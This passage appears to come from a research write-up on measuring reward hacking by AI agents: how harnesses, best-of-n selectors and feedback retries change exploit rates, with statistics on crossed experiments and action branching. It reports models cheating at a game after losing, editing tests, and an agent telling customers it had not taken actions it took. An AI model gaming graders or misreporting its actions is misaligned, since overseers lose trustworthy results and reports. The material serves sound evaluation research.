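Both o3 and GPT-5 cheated more after losing the practice game than after winning it. When Gerson and Aditya only told the model that it had lost, the effect mostly disappeared for o3 and was weaker for GPT-5. Telling a model in the prompt that earlier attempts failed is therefore a poor substitute for letting it fail.

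### Testing selectors on stored attempts

Selection takes the fewest resources to test of any part of the experiment because a tester can study it offline. The tester stores a set of independent attempts at each task, draws smaller groups from the set, and applies any selector to each group.

Suppose the log holds 20 attempts at one task. Thirteen failed, six passed honestly and one passed by an exploit. There are 15,504 ways to draw five of them, and the share of draws that deliver the exploit depends on the selector:

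| Selector | Draws that deliver the exploit |
|---|---|
| Any attempt at random | 5.0% |
| A random attempt among those that passed | 13.1% |
| The top score, where the exploit scores highest | 25.0% |
| An honest pass if there is one | 4.6% |

The tester doesn't have to go through the draws one by one. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, give the exact weight of each attempt when the selector keeps the top score. Rank the M stored attempts from lowest to highest. The attempt in position i wins a draw of n only if the other n − 1 attempts come from the i − 1 below it, so its share of wins is:

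C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(M, n)

For the top attempt of 20 and draws of five, this is 3,876/15,504, or 25%.

Ties need separate treatment because a pass/fail grader gives many attempts the same score. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses C(E, n) − C(L, n) to count the draws of n attempts whose best score equals a given value, where E is the number of attempts with that score or lower and L is the number with a lower score. In the example, E is 20 and L is 13, so 14,217 of the draws (91.7%) contain a pass. With random tie-breaking, each of the seven passing attempts is selected in a seventh of these draws on average, which gives the 13.1%.

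If the selector is a language model that compares candidates with each other, there is no fixed ranking to use. The tester can instead sample a few hundred draws and run the selector on each.

Replay gives unreliable results if the same judgement both selects the attempt and decides whether it is an exploit. Suppose a harness discards every attempt its judge flags, and the tester counts exploits using the same verdicts. The harness can still deliver exploits the judge missed, but the tester will count them as clean, so the measured exploit rate is zero whatever the true rate.

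Shah and Li analyse the numerical version of this problem, in which a noisy judge scores every candidate several times. With three scores per candidate, their method picks a winner using two and evaluates it with the third, then rotates the roles and averages the results. They prove that a fixed table of scores can give an unbiased estimate only if the selector uses fewer scores per candidate than the table contains. Holding out a score removes the effect of luck but not of consistent errors. A judge that always misses edited tests will miss them in the held-out score too, so the exploit labels should come from people or a different judge.

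The 15,504 draws all reuse the same 20 attempts, so they also can't be treated as independent observations. Shah and Li calculate uncertainty from complete, independently sampled prompts, which here means resampling whole tasks.

Replay can't reproduce retries informed by earlier attempts. For example, attempts that each started with an empty memory can't show the repeated hacking in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. Replay also can't reproduce a selector that acts mid-run, because each choice changes what the model sees next.

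### Why percentage points mislead

Suppose a developer replaces model B in a single-attempt harness with model A in the harness that keeps the top score of ten. The delivered exploit rate goes from 0.5% to 18.3%, a rise of 17.8 points. It seems reasonable to ask what share of the rise is due to the harness, but the answer depends on the order of the changes:

- If the model changes first, the rate goes from 0.5% to 2.0% to 18.3%, and the harness accounts for 92% of the rise.
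- If the harness changes first, the rate goes from 0.5% to 4.9% to 18.3%, and the harness accounts for 25%.

Averaging the two gives 58%, but nothing in the data favours that figure over the others.

The trouble is that the effects of the model and the harness don't add on the percentage scale. When the harness delivers an exploit whenever any attempt contains one, the chance of *no* exploit is (1 − p)ⁿ. If P is the delivered exploit rate, then −log(1 − P) is n times −log(1 − p). Taking logarithms again turns the product into a sum:

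log(−log(1 − P)) = log n + log(−log(1 − p))

Statisticians call this the complementary log-log scale. One term contains only the number of attempts, and the other contains only the model's propensity.

| | One attempt | Top score of ten | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −3.90 | −1.60 | 2.30 |
| Model B | −5.30 | −2.99 | 2.30 |
| Difference | 1.39 | 1.39 | |

The harness adds 2.30 (ln 10) for both models. Switching from model B to model A adds 1.39 (ln 4) under both harnesses, which corresponds to a fourfold increase in propensity.

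The effect of feedback on this scale can also be expressed as a number of attempts. Model A's 30.0% with informed retries becomes −1.03, which is 0.57 higher than with independent attempts. Since e⁰·⁵⁷ is about 1.8, ten informed retries carry the same risk as about 18 independent attempts.

Converting these terms back into shares would bring back part of the problem, because the harness's share would rise from 62% with ten attempts to 77% with 100, even though the models are the same. Reporting the terms separately is more informative, as a fourfold difference in propensity, ten attempts, and feedback equivalent to 1.8 times as many attempts.

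### What the slope can show

A tester can plot log(−log(1 − exploit@n)) against log n to check whether attempts behave as if they were independent. The test should use exploit@n rather than the delivered exploit rate, which also depends on the selector.

The slope is 1 if attempts are independent and the exploit rate is the same on every task, but if rates differ between tasks, it is below 1 and usually falls as n grows. With the Beta(0.1, 4.9) distribution of rates, the slope is 0.76 between one and ten attempts and 0.43 between ten and 100.

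A slope above 1 suggests that later attempts are more likely to contain an exploit than earlier ones. If the exploit rate starts at 2% and rises by one percentage point after every clean attempt, exploit@10 is 49%, and the slope from one to ten attempts is 1.5.

These two effects can cancel out. Suppose rates vary across tasks as Beta(0.1, 4.9), but feedback makes each retry as risky as three independent attempts. Ten attempts then carry the risk of 28 independent ones, and exploit@10 is 18.0%. The slope is 0.99, so an analyst looking only at it would wrongly conclude that the tasks were alike and that the model had learned nothing from feedback.

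An experiment can separate the harness's effect from the model's tendency by running the same tasks with independent attempts and with retries informed by feedback. Exploit@10, the share of tasks with at least one exploit in ten attempts, is 11.1% with independent attempts and 18.0% with feedback. On the complementary log-log scale, this gap is equivalent to making only 1.7 times as many attempts, although feedback tripled the risk of an exploit on each retry. These averages understate the effect of feedback because much of the extra risk falls on tasks that would have produced an exploit anyway.

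A statistical model that gives each task its own baseline can correct for much of this. It should use the exploit counts directly, because a task with no exploits has no finite value on the complementary log-log scale.

### What crossed experiments have found

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, used a fully crossed design, running each of four open-weight models in each of five harnesses on the same 156 cases in a simulated bank, for a total of 3,120 episodes. A program used the log of executed actions to score each episode for compliance with banking rules rather than for gaming.

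Averaged across models, the share of correct cases differed by 4.8 percentage points between the best and worst harnesses. The range was 11.5 points for one Qwen model, enough to move it from first to last among the four models, but 1.9 points for one DeepSeek model. The test for an interaction between model and harness gave p = 0.07, so the evidence that harnesses affect some models more than others is only suggestive. Exploits are usually rarer than these mistakes, so a study of gaming would probably need many more runs to detect an interaction.

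The study also shows the value of giving every harness the same tasks. In one harness, a second copy of the model reviewed each action before it ran, and the violation rate fell from 9.6% to 6.4%. Of the 624 matched pairs of episodes, 24 had a violation only without the reviewer and four only with it. A test of those 28 pairs gives p = 0.0002, whereas comparing the two rates without the pairing would give about p = 0.04.

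Huyut found that in 26% of violations, the agent told the customer it had not taken the action it had just taken, which is a good reason to score actions instead of conversations.

Other studies report how much of the variation in scores the harness "explains". *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, while the model explained 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), the scaffold explained 0.5% of the variance in safety results.

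Almost any cause explains very little of the variance in a rare event, so these percentages don't show that the harness is irrelevant. If half the attempts came from model A and half from model B, and one model were four times as likely to exploit the grader, that difference would explain less than 0.5% of the variance in whether an attempt contains an exploit. Most of the variance comes from the randomness of individual attempts. A small average effect can also hide large effects on individual models. The scaffold changed one DeepSeek model's safety result on the TruthfulQA benchmark by up to 47.5 points, and in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* the model Inkling did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the other two.

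The interaction between model and harness can equally well be counted toward either one's share of the variation in scores. *MedicalHarness* (2026) splits this variation into the model, the harness, their interaction and differences between repeated runs. Its "harness share" includes the whole interaction, but the paper also reports the interaction separately, so readers can count it toward the model instead.

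Estimating an interaction between model and harness requires repeated runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) notes that the earlier studies it reviews swapped whole harnesses under a fixed model and ran each combination only once or twice. The paper cites one benchmark in which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model and 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Part of that gap arises because twelve items usually have a wider range than five. If scores follow a normal distribution, the models vary about 2.4 times as much as the harnesses, not the 3.4 times that the ranges suggest.

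*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) counted gaming in one session for each combination of 17 models and 38 tasks. Models hacked in 30.5% of sessions on research-pipeline tasks and 2.9% on the others, and task structure explained much more of the variation than which model was used. But if a model hacked one task and not a similar one, a single session of each can't show whether that difference would recur.

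Averaging across models can hide an interaction between model and harness. In *BAITBENCH*, switching to OpenCode raised the estimated gaming rate for GPT-5.4 by 4.7 points and lowered it for Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 4.2. These effects average close to zero but differ by 8.9 points. The published intervals imply a range of about −2 to +20 points for that difference, so the harness may have no effect on either model, or substantial effects in opposite directions.

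In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues crossed three coding agents with three search strategies. AIDE and Autoresearch favour high-scoring versions of the program, while Linear returns the last one. With Codex, the gap between visible and hidden test results was largest under Autoresearch, and with OpenCode it was largest under AIDE. With Claude Code, it was between 43 and 48 points under all three strategies. The effect of selection therefore seems to depend on the agent whose programs are being selected. Since Codex and Claude Code each combine a model with its maker's software, the experiment can't show whether the model or the software is responsible.

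### Selecting every action

Bhandari and colleagues varied the amount of selection while keeping the model the same, and counted exploits. They used two generators to propose actions (Qwen3.6-35B and K2-Horizon-375B), two selectors to choose among the proposals (Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash), and four or eight proposals per action. They ran each combination, and each generator without a selector, four times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1.

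Picking uniformly at random from several independent proposals is equivalent to taking a single proposal, so the runs without a selector also serve as the random-selector control.

The selectors raised the share of tasks passed, for example from 47.5% to 55.2% for Qwen3.6 with eight proposals. The judging model flagged four of the 430 passing runs without a selector and 13 of the 1,870 with one. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the higher pass rates don't come from reward hacking, and 13 exploits are far too few to explain the improvement.

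The counts are much weaker evidence that selection leaves the exploit rate unchanged. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.2 to 3.1, so selection could have cut the rate by three-quarters or tripled it. Even this interval is too narrow, because 11 of the 17 flagged runs came from four tasks. A tester would need about 2,300 independent passing runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the exploit rate from 1% to 2%.

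The judge examined only passing runs, so the counts also omit any exploits in the 1,260 failed runs, 978 of which had a selector.

The selector's prompt may also have mattered. It asked for the action most likely to make "correct, genuine progress". A selector told to maximise the test score might have favoured more exploits, so the result applies to a fairly well-instructed selector. The judge was a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which was also one of the two selectors, so it could easily share that selector's blind spots.

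For eight ordinary behaviours, such as editing a file or rerunning a failed command, Bhandari and colleagues compared how often the selector's choice showed the behaviour with how often a random choice from the same proposals would have. They could run a more sensitive test for exploits by labelling every proposal and making the same comparison. The runs with a selector contain more than 100,000 choices, so a preference for exploits might be visible even though very few runs ended in one. The comparison would also separate the two models' contributions, since the share of exploits among the proposals depends on the generator and the difference between proposals and choices depends on the selector.

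### Branching a run at one step

The experiments above compare whole runs. Action branching asks whether a particular step within a run made an exploit more likely. The tester copies the run just before the step and lets the model continue many times, then copies it just after the step and does the same. For an outcome m, such as whether the run ends in an exploit, the effect of action Aᵢ is:

E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ] − E[m | A₀, …, Aᵢ₋₁]

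The left-hand average is taken over runs that keep the action, and the right-hand average over runs in which the model chooses again. Gerson and Aditya adapted this formula from research that resampled individual sentences of a model's reasoning. They branch at actions instead, which works even for models that outsiders can use only through an API.

They applied it to four runs in which o3 played tic-tac-toe, two that ended in cheating and two in which the model bought a hint. They made 20 continuations from each branching point. The outcome was the number of runs in which the model took a hint, divided by the number in which it took a hint or cheated.

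The most important step was o3's choice between trying to read the game engine's source code and starting the practice game. Trying to read the code made cheating more likely, even though the engine was compiled and the attempt returned only an error. In one run, the moves towards playing the practice game raised the share of hints from about 0.5 to about 0.8.

The failed action's effect is surprising, because o3 had learned almost nothing from the attempt. Gerson and Aditya don't claim to know why it had one. Each action includes the reasoning that led to it, and in one run the summary of that reasoning mentioned wanting to avoid hints in order to maximise the score. This reasoning could have affected later behaviour more than the attempt to read the code did.

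Twenty continuations also give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the difference between rates of 0.5 and 0.8 runs from about 0.02 to 0.58. Picking the most influential of many steps tends to exaggerate its effect (the winner's curse). Even if none of ten steps had any effect, the largest apparent effect would be around 0.2. A tester could remove this bias by running fresh continuations from the chosen step and using only those to estimate its effect. All four runs pointed to the same kind of choice, which is better evidence than the estimated effect from any one run.

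The same method found no clear pattern for GPT-5. In one GPT-5 run, the most influential steps were ordinary, such as reading the game's code and playing a move. The models may really differ, or the effects on GPT-5 may have been too small or too gradual for this method to detect.

Branching can also test the effect of a message from the harness. For example, a tester could copy a run just before the harness returns a failed test, then show half of the copies the full error and the other half only the word "failed". Any difference in later exploits between the two halves is the effect of showing the full error to that model at that point. Giving the same history to a second model would show how much the response depends on the model.

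Branching a run from an earlier state requires restoring the files and running processes as well as the conversation. Bhandari and colleagues note that this can be impractical in many settings, which is one reason their selector chooses an action before anything runs. Where branching is possible, the tester should branch many runs at a few steps each, because a message's effect in one run may not carry over to another.
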